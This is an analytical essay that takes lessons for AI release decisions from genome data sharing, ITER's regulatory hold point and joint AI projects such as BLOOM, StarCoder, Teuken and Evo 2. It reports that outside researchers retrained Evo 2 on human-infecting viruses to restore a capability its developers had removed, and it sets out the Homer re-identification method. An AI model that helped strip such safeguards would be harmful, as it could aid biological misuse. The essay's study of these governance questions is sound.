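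In January 2003 about 40 producers and users of data, journal editors and funders met in Fort Lauderdale, Florida. They extended the Bermuda principles to all sequence data and to other "community resource projects", whose main purpose is to create something for other scientists to use. The Wellcome Trust's *Sharing Data from Large-scale Biological Research Projects* (2003) divides responsibility among three groups. Funders should require free release and pay centres enough to analyse their own data. Producers should release data immediately and publish a description of the project at the start, so that users have something to cite. Users should cite it and respect the producers' interest in publishing the first major analysis.

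The agreement placed no formal restrictions on use, so users were bound only by courtesy. The participants accepted that some people would abuse the system and judged this a necessary risk. Disputes followed over whether data producers had a right to publish first, and in 2019 a group of 50 scientists proposed updating the agreement, according to Berkeley Lab's *Updating the Genome Data Sharing Agreement* (2019). Courtesy is a tolerable safeguard when the usual result of bad behaviour is that somebody loses credit for a paper. It would be much weaker protection against somebody who downloaded a model's weights to do harm.

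### Pooled data that could identify people

The Bermuda rules covered a reference genome, which describes no particular patient. Later studies compared thousands of people with and without a disease at hundreds of thousands of points where human DNA commonly varies. Researchers kept each person's data private but often published averages for each group, such as how common a given variant was among patients. Hardly anyone thought these averages could identify a participant.

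Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that they could. Their method needs a DNA profile of the person and a reference group of similar ancestry. At each point it calculates

D = |Y − P| − |Y − M|

Here Y is the person's value for a variant (0, 0.5 or 1 for no copies, one or two), P is the variant's frequency in the reference group and M is its frequency in the study. If the person took part, their DNA pulled M slightly towards Y, so D is above zero on average. In a study of 1,000 people, one participant shifts each frequency by at most a tenth of a percentage point. This is too small to detect at one variant, but the shifts add up over hundreds of thousands of variants. In laboratory mixtures, Homer and colleagues detected people who had supplied less than 0.1% of the DNA.

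An attacker could therefore learn that somebody belonged to the patient group, and so had the disease. The practical danger was limited because the attacker first needed the person's DNA profile. Statisticians also found weaknesses in the method. In *Public Access to Genome-Wide Data*, Bruce Weir pointed to work showing that correlations between neighbouring variants could make its results wrong.

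On 25 August 2008, four days before the paper was published, the NIH took the averages off its public websites (NIH, 2008). Open Access News (2008) reported that Elizabeth Nabel, who helped oversee the data, called the likelihood of a privacy breach "quite low" and said the agency wanted to err on the side of caution. The Wellcome Trust also restricted access. But the files had been free to download, and neither funder could delete copies people had already saved.

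Somebody had found a new way to use the data, which had not changed since its release. Anyone who publishes an AI model's weights runs the same risk, because others may later find a misuse that no tester thought of.

The NIH already had a more cautious way to share data, through a database it had set up in 2006 with two levels of access. Anyone could see the summaries, but researchers who wanted data on individuals had to apply, state their purpose and accept conditions on its use. In 2008 the NIH moved the averages from the open level to the controlled one. Ten years later it moved most of them back, a change announced in *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers* (Green, 2018). By then the agency had concluded that the benefits were large and the risk to privacy low. According to NHGRI's *Access to Genomic Summary Results*, it kept extra protection available for sensitive studies,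 such as those of isolated communities or stigmatised conditions.

Controls on individual data have since become stricter. In April 2025 the NIH barred institutions in "countries of concern" from its controlled data, including those in China, which had helped to sequence the genome. In September it set compulsory security standards for the databases that hold such data. In December it proposed a single policy on which human data must remain controlled, including genomic data, health and financial information, and images of faces, according to COSSA's *NIH Requests Public Input on New Human Data Protection Policies*. The public could comment until March 2026.

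Graded access lets a funder loosen or tighten the terms later, and the NIH has done both. It could act within days in 2008 because it ran the database and did not have to wait for its partners to agree. An AI consortium that kept its model on its own computers would have much the same flexibility, but it would still need a firm rule about who could tighten the terms.

### An ethics programme without a veto

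Few scientific projects had ever spent as much on studying their own consequences as the American part of the Human Genome Project. It set aside 3% of its budget for research on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI), and raised the share to 5% in 1992. By about 1994 Congress had provided more than $21 million for grants to outside researchers, according to its Office of Technology Assessment.

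The money paid for work on gene patents, genetic testing and discrimination, among other subjects. Such research informed the long campaign for the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which stops American health insurers and employers from using people's genetic information against them. It is hard to say how much credit the programme deserves, because the law passed five years after the project ended and many others had campaigned for it.

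Critics complained that the programme could study the project but not change it. It depended on the agencies that paid for the sequencing and had no authority over what the centres did. In 1992 a House of Representatives committee called for an independent review of policy on these questions. The people who drew up the release rules in Bermuda were mainly gene mappers, sequencers, computing experts and officials.

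Defenders replied that the programme was meant to inform decisions made by others. Only lawmakers could ban discrimination by insurers, and scholars who won grants through peer review were free to criticise the project. Defenders could also fairly say that there was little reason to give ethicists a veto over sequencing a reference genome, since most of the foreseeable harm would come from how other people later used genetic information.

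This is a good defence of the genome programme, but it would not work as well for an AI consortium, because the partners' own decision to release a model could cause harm before any legislature had time to respond. A safety team with 5% of the budget could produce excellent research, and the partners could still release a model the team thought dangerous. To prevent that, the partners would have to give the team, or an outsider who could see its findings, the power to delay a release.

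## What keeps partners to their commitments, and who can stop the work?

For years, members of the fusion project ITER delivered parts late, and its central office could do little about it. But in 2022 the French nuclear regulator refused to let ITER start joining the sections of the reactor vessel, and the governments paying for the project could not overrule the regulator.

### How ITER divided the work

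ITER's seven members wanted their own companies to learn how to build a fusion reactor, so they divided the manufacture of its parts among themselves. Under the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006), each member contributes through its own procurement body, called a domestic agency. The ITER Organization, the central office in France, is responsible for the machine's design, assembly and safety.

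Bernard Bigot, who became Director-General in March 2015, explained how this worked in *Nuclear physics pull together for fusion*. For each package of work, the central office wrote the specifications and signed an arrangement with a domestic agency. The agency then invited bids and hired a manufacturer. The manufacturer answered to the agency, which was legally independent of the central office. If parts from two countries did not fit together, the central office had to solve the problem, but it had no contract with either manufacturer. It could only ask the agencies to order a change, and they would then argue about who should pay.

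The vacuum vessel, the steel ring in which fusion will take place, was a particularly bad case. Europe was to make seven of its nine sectors and South Korea the other two. Each had its own manufacturing techniques and tolerances and had to build and test its own mock-ups. The central office then had to join the sectors. Any change to one part affected others, so requests went back and forth between the office, the agencies and the companies. Bigot wrote that this had already cost tens of millions of euros.

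Unresolved disputes could go to the ITER Council, where the members' governments are represented. The agreement requires unanimity for the most important decisions, such as appointing the Director-General, setting the total budget or changing how members share the costs. On most other matters, members must first seek consensus, but if they fail, they can hold a vote weighted by contribution. Science (2014) reported that in practice the Council acted only when everyone agreed. Agencies that disliked what the central office wanted sometimes went behind its back and pressured it through their Council delegates. Bigot told Nuclear Engineering International that one technical argument had gone on for six years without a definite answer.

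An AI consortium could easily divide its work in the same way, with one partner preparing the data and another training the model. Whoever was responsible for the finished model would need the right to require both partners to make changes.

### The 2013 assessment and the reforms

Every two years the ITER Council must appoint an independent assessor, who has full access to staff and records, to examine ITER's management. In 2013 William Madia, a former director of two American national laboratories, did the assessment with two other Americans, according to Fusion Power Associates' *ITER Council Focuses on Management* (2014).

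Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014) reported that Madia's team had warned that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control". The team called the leadership weak and found that the central office did not see its success as depending on the agencies' success. It also found too many senior managers, partly because staff nationalities had to match each member's share of the funding. It blamed the Council's habit of acting only unanimously for much of the damage to cost and schedule. By then the expected completion date had slipped from 2016 to 2020, and the estimated cost had tripled to at least €16 billion.

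The assessors made 11 recommendations, including appointing a new Director-General sooner than planned, employing far fewer senior managers, setting a realistic schedule and strengthening the culture of nuclear safety. They also called for better systems engineering, which ensures that all the parts work together. They told the Council to "start acting like the board of directors that you are". The Council accepted every recommendation in February 2014 but let only a few managers and Council members read the report. Robert Iotti, the Council's chairman, said that members feared outsiders would take it as proof of a major failure. The *New Yorker* soon published a leaked summary.

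Bigot took the job on the condition that he would have full authority over the project. The table lists the main changes, as Bigot and Physics Today's *New ITER head is confident the fusion energy project will succeed* (2015) described them.

| Problem | Change from 2015 |
|---|---|
| Technical disputes went on for months or years | The Director-General can make any technical decision in the project's interest. If an agency head disagrees, the Council must settle the matter quickly. |
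| The agencies and the central office worked separately | An executive project board brings their heads together at least once a month. |
| Members argued over who should pay for design changes | The Director-General controls a reserve fund to which all members contribute. |
| Nationality influenced senior appointments | The Director-General chooses the best-qualified people, and only the two deputies need the Council's approval. |

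The reserve fund was probably the most useful of these reforms, because it let the Director-General order a design change and spread the cost among all the members. Without the fund, an agency had good reason to oppose a sensible change that it would have to pay for itself. Bigot thought that such a fund should equal about 20% of manufacturing costs, but he expected to get only "several percent". An AI consortium could use a similar fund to share the cost of repairs when a partner's work failed a safety test, which would give the partner less reason to hide the problem.

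The reforms did not put ITER on schedule. In June 2016 the Council set December 2025 as the date for first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion happens, according to Nuclear Engineering International. ITER missed that date too. Nuclear News' *ITER leaders propose a decade of work before D-D operations in 2035* (2024) reported a new plan, which Bigot's successor, Pietro Barabaschi, presented in June 2024. ITER would start with a more complete machine and begin fusion experiments with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, in 2035. Experiments with the more powerful fuel that ITER exists to test would move from 2035 to 2039. Barabaschi estimated the extra cost at €5 billion.

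Nobody has a reliable figure for ITER's total cost, because the members mostly contribute parts and each values them in its own currency. In October 2025 the European Court of Auditors warned that Europe's share alone had risen by €4.2 billion to €25.8 billion (Feore, 2026, *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market*). Yet *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (Voltgrid News, 2026) repeats a trade-press estimate of €22 billion for the whole project.

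ITER has done better under the new plan. By late November 2026 it had placed seven of the nine vessel sectors in the reactor pit, about six months ahead of schedule, and it expected to place the last two by mid-2027. But the schedule is only two years old, which makes it easier to stay ahead of than a ten-year-old one, and the sectors still have to be welded.

### Votes, audits and milestones

CERN's rules suspend the vote of a state in arrears, which gives governments a reason to pay. It is hard to know how often this has worked, because governments rarely admit that they paid to avoid a penalty. ITER's agreement has no such penalty. Members that contribute more have more weight in a vote, but this makes no difference when a decision must be unanimous, as it must for the budget, so a member that delivers an essential part years late can still veto the budget.

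Outside audits helped at ITER, but the first critical ones changed little. In 2011 an Indian team had already raised many of the management problems that Madia's report later described. By the time the Council received Madia's report, the United States had threatened more than once to withdraw its money. In April 2014 Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate subcommittee responsible for that money, threatened to delete the entire $150 million requested for the following year. Iotti said the Council's attitude had changed since 2011, and fear of losing a member may well have been part of the reason.

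Some of the most useful auditors worked for individual members. The US Government Accountability Office found the international schedule unreliable. European auditors pointed out that the EU's construction budget had doubled to €6.6 billion, according to Parltrack, a website that follows the European Parliament. Both published their findings, whereas the Council had kept Madia's report to itself. The partners in an AI consortium should therefore let each other's auditors examine the project and publish what they find.

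Milestones had little effect as long as members lost nothing by missing them. In 2014 an American official defended the $150 million request as appropriate because ITER had no agreed schedule. This put pressure on the managers, but the head of the American ITER office warned that such a small sum would delay the project further. Withholding money is a clumsy way to punish lateness when everyone else is waiting for the late part. It would be better to pay for each piece of work on delivery and have a second supplier ready, though ITER could seldom afford two suppliers.

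### How the regulator held back the vessel

A hold point is a stage of construction that a builder may not begin without a regulator's agreement. France authorised ITER as a nuclear installation in November 2012, and a year later its nuclear safety authority, the ASN, set the hold points. ITER needed the ASN's permission to assemble the reactor. As ITER's head of safety and quality, Perrier (2022) explained in *Tokamak assembly hold point* that assembly here meant welding the first two vessel sectors together, a step that engineers consider irreversible.

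ITER applied on 1 February 2021, and the ASN had a year to decide. It refused on 25 January 2022. Several of the reasons in its letter (ASN, 2022) concerned radiation. Fusion releases neutrons that make the surrounding materials radioactive, and ITER was planning for more neutrons than the design limit. Its maps of radiation levels did not properly account for the gradual build-up of radioactivity, so ITER could not use them to show that workers would be safe. ITER had also not finished designing the shielding, and it was uncertain how much radioactive material an accident could release.

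Extra shielding would make the machine heavier, and the ASN was not convinced that the building could support it. The building stands on a concrete slab, which rests on bearings that protect it from earthquakes. ITER's calculations left out recent changes in weight, the most extreme earthquake the plant had to withstand, and the fact that the slab had come away from some of its bearings. The ASN had let ITER pour the concrete in 2014 but had asked for proof, before any equipment went in, that the slab could carry the load. Finally, the first two vessel sectors did not have the right dimensions, so the planned welding might not work.

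To get permission, ITER had to settle its design and submit a complete new safety file. The ASN advised it to hold a thorough design review with outside experts first, and urged it to avoid any hard-to-reverse work on the faulty sectors.

ITER's managers first treated the refusal as a short interruption. Perrier wrote that it had not affected the schedule and that ITER aimed to supply the main answers by the middle of 2022. In May ITER lowered the first sector into the pit. Later that year it announced that corrosion had damaged the thermal shields, which protect the reactor's very cold magnets from heat. It had to take the sector out again, according to World Nuclear News' *Defects found in two key components of ITER's tokamak*. This would have been much harder if ITER had already welded the sector to another one. The hold point was meant to keep this kind of mistake reversible, though it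 may not have made the difference here, because the second sector was months from being ready.

Four years after the refusal, ITER still did not have permission to weld. It planned to apply again in 2026, according to ASNR, the body that replaced the ASN in 2025. Meanwhile, it has replaced the vessel's beryllium lining with tungsten and stopped trying to prove in advance that the reactor would be safe for its whole life. It will instead use the results of each phase of operation to support the safety case for the next. The ASN thought this suited an experiment, but warned that ITER could complete one phase and then find that it could not show the next to be safe. A consortium training a series of increasingly capable AI models would run the same risk.

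The regulator did not cause all these changes, since ITER also had to repair defective parts and recover from the pandemic. One change may weaken the hold point. ITER had planned to weld the sectors in groups of three but now intends to weld all nine at once, according to slides by Becoulet. The regulator will be able to judge a more complete design, but the whole vessel may already be in the pit by then, so refusing would be far more expensive than in 2022.

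### Why the governments could not overrule it

ITER's members had agreed to obey the regulator before construction began. Their agreement gives ITER many of the immunities of an international organisation, but it also requires ITER to follow French nuclear safety law and bars it from using immunity to avoid doing so. The ITER Council cannot vote to bypass the regulator either, because any decision on safety or licensing needs the consent of the European side, as host. CERN, by contrast, writes its own safety rules.

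It also helped that the ASN had set the hold point more than seven years before ITER applied, so nobody could plausibly accuse it of inventing a requirement to block the project. The burden of proof was on ITER, which could not start welding until it had shown that the vessel was safe. An AI consortium would do well to copy this rule, because partners who disagreed about a danger would then have to stop work while they argued.

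The ASN did not pay for ITER and would gain nothing from an early start, and the government could not dismiss its commissioners for an unwelcome decision. But it was a French body, and France had worked hard to win the site. That makes its refusal more impressive, though a regulator in that position might find it harder to end the project than to delay it.

The regulator's main weakness was its dependence on ITER for information. According to the ASN's report on 2021, ITER had not told it about faults in the vessel's welds, and inspectors had trouble getting all the documents they asked for during one inspection. A year later the ASN criticised a lack of safety culture in the way ITER handled some manufacturing faults. If the people building a system can withhold bad results, a hold point will catch only the problems they choose to report.

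The regulator has also been willing to waive rules that do not fit a fusion reactor. In April 2026 it exempted the vessel from the rules for pressure equipment, because magnetic forces matter more than pressure in its design, as ITER Organization's *Key ruling on ITER vessel strengthens fit-for-purpose fusion regulatory approach* (2026) explains.

### The collider that Congress cancelled

The American Superconducting Super Collider was to be an 87-kilometre ring under Texas, with nearly three times the LHC's planned energy. The Reagan administration approved it in 1987 at an estimated cost of $4.4 billion. By 1993 the estimate had reached about $11 billion. The government had counted on other countries for well over $1 billion, but they pledged very little, and Japan, its main hope, never committed. Congress cancelled the collider in October 1993, after the project had spent about $2 billion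 and dug more than 20 kilometres of tunnel. Cancelling it was easy because Congress voted on the funding every year and the project had few foreign partners to object.

CERN's member states approved the LHC a little over a year later. In 2001 CERN revealed that the LHC also needed more money than planned, roughly 850 million Swiss francs. The member states kept the project going and continued to pay their regular contributions under the CERN treaty, while CERN borrowed money, cut other research and started the machine later. CERN also controlled the accelerator and placed most of the contracts for it, so it had much more power over its suppliers than ITER's central office did.

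The LHC had other advantages besides the treaty. CERN already had a suitable tunnel, smaller accelerators to feed the new one and people who had built such machines before. In *Tunnel Visions* (2015), the historians Michael Riordan, Lillian Hoddeson and Adrienne Kolb attribute much of the American collider's failure to the decision to start a new laboratory at a new site, where physicists clashed with managers from the defence industry. The end of the Cold War and pressure to reduce the federal deficit also made the collider an easy target for cuts.

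### Do treaties protect projects or trap their members?

American policy on ITER gives a better comparison because it involves the same country and the same project before and after a treaty. In the late 1990s, when ITER was still a design, Congress cut off the money and the United States left. It returned in 2003 and signed the agreement in 2006. In 2014 a Senate subcommittee ordered another withdrawal, but Congress left the order out of the final budget. Under the agreement, no member could withdraw during the first ten years, and any that left later would still owe its share of the construction costs. The treaty probably helped keep the United States in, although it could not make Congress provide enough money each year.

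CERN could end its cooperation with Russia by letting their agreements lapse. But Russia is a full member of ITER, whose agreement has no procedure for expelling a member, and it was still taking part in September 2026 despite EU sanctions, according to Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026). Europe also relies on Russian expertise and technology for the reactor, so the treaty is unlikely to be the only reason Russia remains.

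A fair criticism of such rules is that they protect bad projects as well as good ones. Ending ITER early would require the agreement of all seven members. Even when its estimated cost had tripled, a member would have saved little by leaving, so it had little reason to ask whether the reactor was still worth building. Congress did ask that about the Texas collider, and cancelled it. That saved perhaps $9 billion in further spending, but American physicists lost a machine that might have found the Higgs boson before CERN did. Nobody can yet say whether ITER's members were right to continue, because the reactor has not run.

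A durable treaty would be dangerous for a joint AI laboratory if the only way to stop a model were to dissolve the laboratory. The partners can avoid this by giving someone the power to stop one model without closing the laboratory. ITER has a similar arrangement. Its members cannot easily abandon the reactor, but a regulator that none of them controls through the Council has kept them from welding it together.

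## How have organisations that build AI models together decided on release?

Most joint AI projects that have finished a language model set out to publish it. Their members argued less about whether to release the model than about the terms, such as whose data they could train on and what users had to agree to.

### BLOOM, a model built for release

BigScience began with an offer of computing time. In late 2020 and early 2021, Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, talked to the French public bodies that build and run the Jean Zay supercomputer. They decided to train a very large language model on it in the open. In *BigScience*, Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022) explain that private companies trained most such models at the time, with no oversight from other researchers or from the people the models were most likely to hurt.

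More than 1,200 people registered, though the organisers could trace contributions to the published work to only 365 of them. Members formed 30 working groups on subjects such as data, engineering, evaluation and law. The groups were supposed to decide by consensus, which meant answering the concerns of everyone directly affected by a decision or with relevant expertise before going ahead. Members also wrote an ethical charter committing the project to inclusivity, openness and responsibility. Many of them had no time to debate it, so the organisers put the final version to them in a questionnaire. This reached more people but gave them less chance to discuss individual points.

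Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025), in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, report that in practice Hugging Face's chief scientific officer had the final say on decisions. Between 12 and 45 of the company's employees worked on the project full time, and only Hugging Face dealt with the supercomputer's administrators. Akiki and his co-authors, several of whom worked for the company, acknowledge that it often put its own staff on a problem when consensus was too slow for a deadline. They doubt that the project would have succeeded otherwise.

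The supercomputer's schedule also limited what members could decide. BigScience had the machine only for a set period, so the training data had to be ready by a fixed date. Ideally, one group would have finished the rules for handling data before another began collecting it, but the two groups had to do much of this work at the same time. An AI consortium that borrows its computers will face the same pressure, and safety checks are an obvious thing to cut short when its time on the machine is running out.

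Training took about three and a half months. The resulting model, BLOOM, has 176 billion parameters (individual weights), about as many as OpenAI's GPT-3, and covers 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM*, describe the public release of a language model as the collaboration's goal, so keeping BLOOM private would have meant abandoning the reason most members had joined.

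Members disagreed about the licence. *Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Talat and colleagues, 2022) reports that they first considered banning commercial use. They dropped the idea because commercial use was hard to define and non-commercial uses could also be harmful. Instead, they wrote a licence that lets anyone use the model free of charge but prohibits 13 kinds of use. They drew the list from sources including the project's charter, its documentation of the model's limits and the European Union's draft AI law.

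BigScience had published this licence before it finished testing the model. On 28 June 2022, shortly before the release, Jernite and colleagues linked to the licence and to a set of tests still in development, which they planned to run during and after the last phase of training. They wrote that release decisions should rest on an extensive understanding of what a model can do, and admitted that their tests for bias could find problems but not rule them out. They did not say what result would have led BigScience to hold BLOOM back.

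A licence of this kind helps people who want to behave well and gives the owner grounds to complain about those who don't, but it cannot prevent misuse by someone who has downloaded the weights. BigScience was also badly placed to enforce a licence because it never became a legal entity. Its organisers thought that setting up a legal entity would take too long, and an informal project let company employees join without their managers' formal approval. As a result, nobody had an obvious duty to look for violations or sue over them.

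The list of banned uses also included some that its drafters might have wanted to allow. One rule requires people who publish text from BLOOM to say that a machine wrote it. When BigScience invited comments in yjernite's *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a researcher pointed out that this would prohibit hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, a technique that could one day help people get around censorship. A BigScience member promised to discuss the objection with colleagues, but the model had already been published under the licence, so it was too late to change the terms for people who had downloaded it.

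In August 2022 BigScience published a similar licence that developers could apply to any AI model. The idea spread well beyond BigScience, and by June 2025 about 77,000 models on Hugging Face carried a licence of this kind, but about 400,000 carried one of the most common open licences, which do not restrict what people use a model for.

### BigCode and the rights of the people in the data

In September 2022 Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow launched BigCode, which applied BigScience's approach to models that write computer code. This time the two companies signed a research agreement first. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) describes how the project was run. By May 2023 the project had 675 participants in 62 countries. If a working group could not settle a question, its leader arranged a discussion, and a steering committee broke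 any remaining tie. One employee from each company co-led the committee, and the companies also supplied the computers. The two companies therefore controlled both the computers and the final decision, which at least made it clear to everyone who held power.

BigCode focused mainly on the programmers whose work it used. It collected code from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share software, and kept only files whose licences allowed wide reuse without requiring credit. In November 2022 it added a tool that let programmers check whether their code was in the collection and ask BigCode to remove it. The request took two clicks, and the system automatically checked that it came from the code's owner.

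By the time BigCode prepared the data for its main model, StarCoder, only 44 people had opted out. Hughes and colleagues also report interviews and workshops with 50 people, mostly from North America and Europe, none of whom wanted to withdraw their code. Many programmers probably never heard about the opt-out tool, so these findings don't necessarily mean that programmers were content. Some of those who did opt out said that BigCode should have asked permission first, or that it was unfair to use their work without paying for it. Other people can also legally copy open code into their own projects, and the original author's opt-out request did not remove those copies.

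Privacy was a harder problem because nobody could reliably delete a particular fact from a model that had already learned it. BigCode therefore tried to remove personal information before training. It paid 1,399 people in 35 countries to mark names, email addresses, passwords and similar details in 12,000 samples of code, then used their labels to train a program that found and masked such details in the rest. The program scored 90% on a standard measure of accuracy, so it still missed some private information.

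This check came at the right time, before anyone could copy the weights. BigCode could not recall copies of its dataset either, which users had downloaded more than 50,000 times by May 2023. Its terms required users to switch to the newest version, from which BigCode had removed the code of people who had opted out, but it had to trust them to do so.

BigCode was less thorough about what its models might do. Hughes and colleagues list malware and insecure code among the project's main concerns, and BigCode's licences restrict harmful uses, including generating malware. Anyone who passes on StarCoder or a modified version must include similar restrictions. The governance card does not set a level of hacking ability at which BigCode would have withheld a model. That omission was defensible when BigCode released StarCoder in May 2023, because the model roughly matched an older one that OpenAI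 already offered to customers. BigCode released a successor in 2024, and *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) referred readers to the same card and recommended it as an example for other open projects.

### Consortia with grants and contracts

Governments have since paid for more formal projects. OpenGPT-X, which ran from 2022 to March 2025, received about €14 million from the German economics ministry. Its ten partners included two institutes of the Fraunhofer research organisation, the Jülich research centre, several companies and a public broadcaster. Linåker and colleagues found that the grant agreement gave each partner a specific role. For example, the technical university in Dresden handled evaluation, and Jülich supplied the supercomputer.

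In November 2024 the partners released Teuken-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that covers all 24 official EU languages. They published one version for research and another that also allowed commercial use. According to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Multilingual and Open Source*, the two performed about equally well. Some of the datasets used to teach the research version to follow instructions did not allow commercial use, so copyright rather than danger determined who could use each version.

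Neither the model card nor the announcement for OpenGPT-X's Teuken model says who decided that it was fit to publish, or whether any partner objected. *Model Card for Teuken-7B-instruct-commercial-v0.4* names the people who prepared the data, trained the model and evaluated it. It also lists nine managers, all from research institutes and none from the partner companies. The card warns that the model may produce offensive or harmful text. It also says that the base model, which the partners had not yet trained to follow instructions, was available only on request, but gives no reason.

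The partners did test for toxic language. *Teuken-7B-Base & Teuken-7B-Instruct* (2024) compares the model with six others on prompts that tend to provoke insults and profanity. Teuken gave a toxic reply about 8% of the time, compared with 11% for a descendant of BLOOM and 17% for a model from Meta. The BLOOM descendant's replies were slightly less toxic on average than Teuken's.

These results are limited as evidence for a release decision. The test covered only five of the model's 24 languages, all of them widely spoken. It also examined a version trained on six trillion tokens, or fragments of text, whereas the commercial version released in November 2024 was trained on four trillion, so the scores do not show what the partners knew when they published that first model. The scores also do not cover deliberate misuse, though a model of this size was unlikely to give a criminal much that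 larger public models did not.

The partners later offered newer versions of Teuken, including the underlying model, for non-commercial use, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *OpenGPT-X*. Companies that wanted to sell products based on Teuken still had to use the older commercial version.

OpenEuroLLM, a larger project of the same type, started in February 2025 with 20 organisations and a budget of €37.4 million, more than half of it from the EU. Charles University in Prague coordinates it, and several European supercomputing centres take part. Its members Fraunhofer, Jülich and the German company Aleph Alpha also belonged to OpenGPT-X. The partners promised from the start to produce open models for Europe's languages. If they later found that a model was too dangerous to publish, they would have to explain to their funder why they had not delivered the promised model. A funder could remove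 the pressure to publish by stating in the grant that a well-documented decision not to release also counts as a result.

The Swiss model Apertus came out in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Two universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, built it with CSCS, the national supercomputing centre. The paper *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) lists three leaders, two from EPFL and one from ETH, and 12 advisers, including two people from CSCS and two from Vischer, a law firm. The project therefore included both the organisation that supplied the computers and lawyers who understood the rules on data, whereas in BigScience only Hugging Face dealt with the supercomputer's staff.

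Apertus's developers also left out data from websites that had asked AI companies not to collect it, even if they had gathered the data before the request. To deal with privacy complaints after release, they let people request the removal of personal information that the model reproduces. They then add that information to a filter that blocks it in the model's answers. They advise users to download a new filter every six months, but it works only for those who install it.

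### What developers in 14 projects said

In the broadest comparison of such projects, Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects in North America, Europe, Africa and Asia about how people worked together, why they took part and who made the decisions. They grouped the projects into five types.

| Type of project | Example | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
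| One company | Meta's Llama | The company |
| One research institute | AI Singapore's SEA-LION | The institute, with some influence from partners and donors |
| Several institutes | OpenGPT-X | The partners, in roles set by their agreement |
| Volunteers with a non-profit sponsor | EleutherAI's Pythia | A core group in or close to the non-profit |
| Volunteers with a company sponsor | BigScience's BLOOM | Working groups, with the company often having the final say |

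Volunteers could do a great deal in the last two types, but a small group still controlled the most important decisions. A developer from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, said that its core team decides what happens to the software that thousands of people rely on, while volunteers run many of its other projects. The same developer thought BigScience had shown the weakness of committees, which took a lot of time and produced compromise more often than agreement. That is the view of one person from a different organisation, but some BigScience members also asked for more steering in a survey at the end of the project, to which only 24 people replied.

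Linåker and colleagues also describe the "soft power" of partners and donors, on whom even a single institute depends. They do not single out suppliers of computers, but the description fits these suppliers well because they can often decide when training starts and whether there will be time for another attempt.

The interviews also showed that few outsiders take part while developers are training a model, because the work requires scarce computers and specialist skills. Many more join after the release, when they can adapt the model and test it. Testing after release is a sensible way to find mistakes in most software, but it would come too late for a dangerous model. Some developers let selected partners try a model early. AI Singapore, for example, does this so that partners can report problems. A consortium could use the same arrangement for safety tests, as long as the testers could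 delay the release.

The study cannot show how often joint projects decide against release. It looked for projects among frequently downloaded models on Hugging Face, so it would have missed any group that kept its model private for safety reasons. Its purpose was to study cooperation rather than refusals to release. One of its four authors also worked for Hugging Face, which ran two of the projects, although the study openly describes how much power the company had in BigScience.

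### Microsoft and OpenAI

Deciding on release was harder for Microsoft and OpenAI, because they shared some of the most capable models in the world. OpenAI developed the models, and Microsoft supplied money and computers and built the models into its own products. They set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review new models for serious risks before the public could use them.

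In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without waiting for the board's approval. The New York Times reported the test in June 2024, citing Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Microsoft at first denied that it had used GPT-4 in India, then confirmed that it had.

OpenAI's directors were not told about the missing approval. In *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the journalist Keach Hagey writes that one of them found out when an employee mentioned it in a hallway. She also reports that Altman told the directors the joint board had approved three new features of GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, asked for the paperwork and found that the joint board had approved only one.

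The Indian test is the clearest known failure of a joint release procedure in AI, although nobody has shown that it hurt anyone. Microsoft had the model, the computers and the users, so it could start a test whether or not the board had met. A software company can give a model to a small share of its users without anyone outside noticing, whereas ITER could not have welded its reactor vessel without the French regulator finding out. A joint board therefore needs either control over access to the model or a reliable way to see who is using it.

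In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on another joint check. If OpenAI declared that it had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. The reason was largely financial, because OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would also end at that point or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI.

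The panel was a sensible answer to a conflict of interest, since OpenAI would have gained from declaring AGI early and Microsoft from denying it. But its task was to judge how capable a system was, and it had no power to decide whether the system was safe or to prevent its release. In April 2026 the companies changed the terms again, so that OpenAI's payments would continue until 2030 regardless of its technical progress. This removed much of the panel's commercial purpose. The companies had shown they could write precise rules for judging a powerful model when money depended on the answer, which makes the looseness of their earlier safety procedure harder to excuse.

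### Has a joint project ever held back?

None of the publicly funded or volunteer projects described here is known to have withheld a finished model because it was too dangerous. This is weak evidence that they would have been unwilling to do so, because BLOOM, StarCoder and Teuken were no more capable than models that companies already offered. Withholding them would have protected few people and deprived researchers of something useful. The partners would face a different choice if they had built one of the strongest models in the world.

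The nearest thing to a counterexample is Evo 2, a biology model that the Arc Institute released in February 2025. Arc, a non-profit research organisation in California, built it with the chip company Nvidia and several universities. Evo 2 learned from DNA much as a language model learns from text, and it can generate new genetic sequences. Its developers feared that somebody might use it to design dangerous viruses, so they trained it without any viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants. They then checked that the model performed poorly on those viruses.

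Evo 2's developers decided before training, when this was still easy, to limit what their model could do, but they also published its weights. Later in 2025, other researchers trained a copy of Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans and restored some of the missing ability. Partners therefore need to test what a determined outsider could add to a model, as well as what it can already do, before they publish its weights.

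## Who answers for harm done by a jointly built model?

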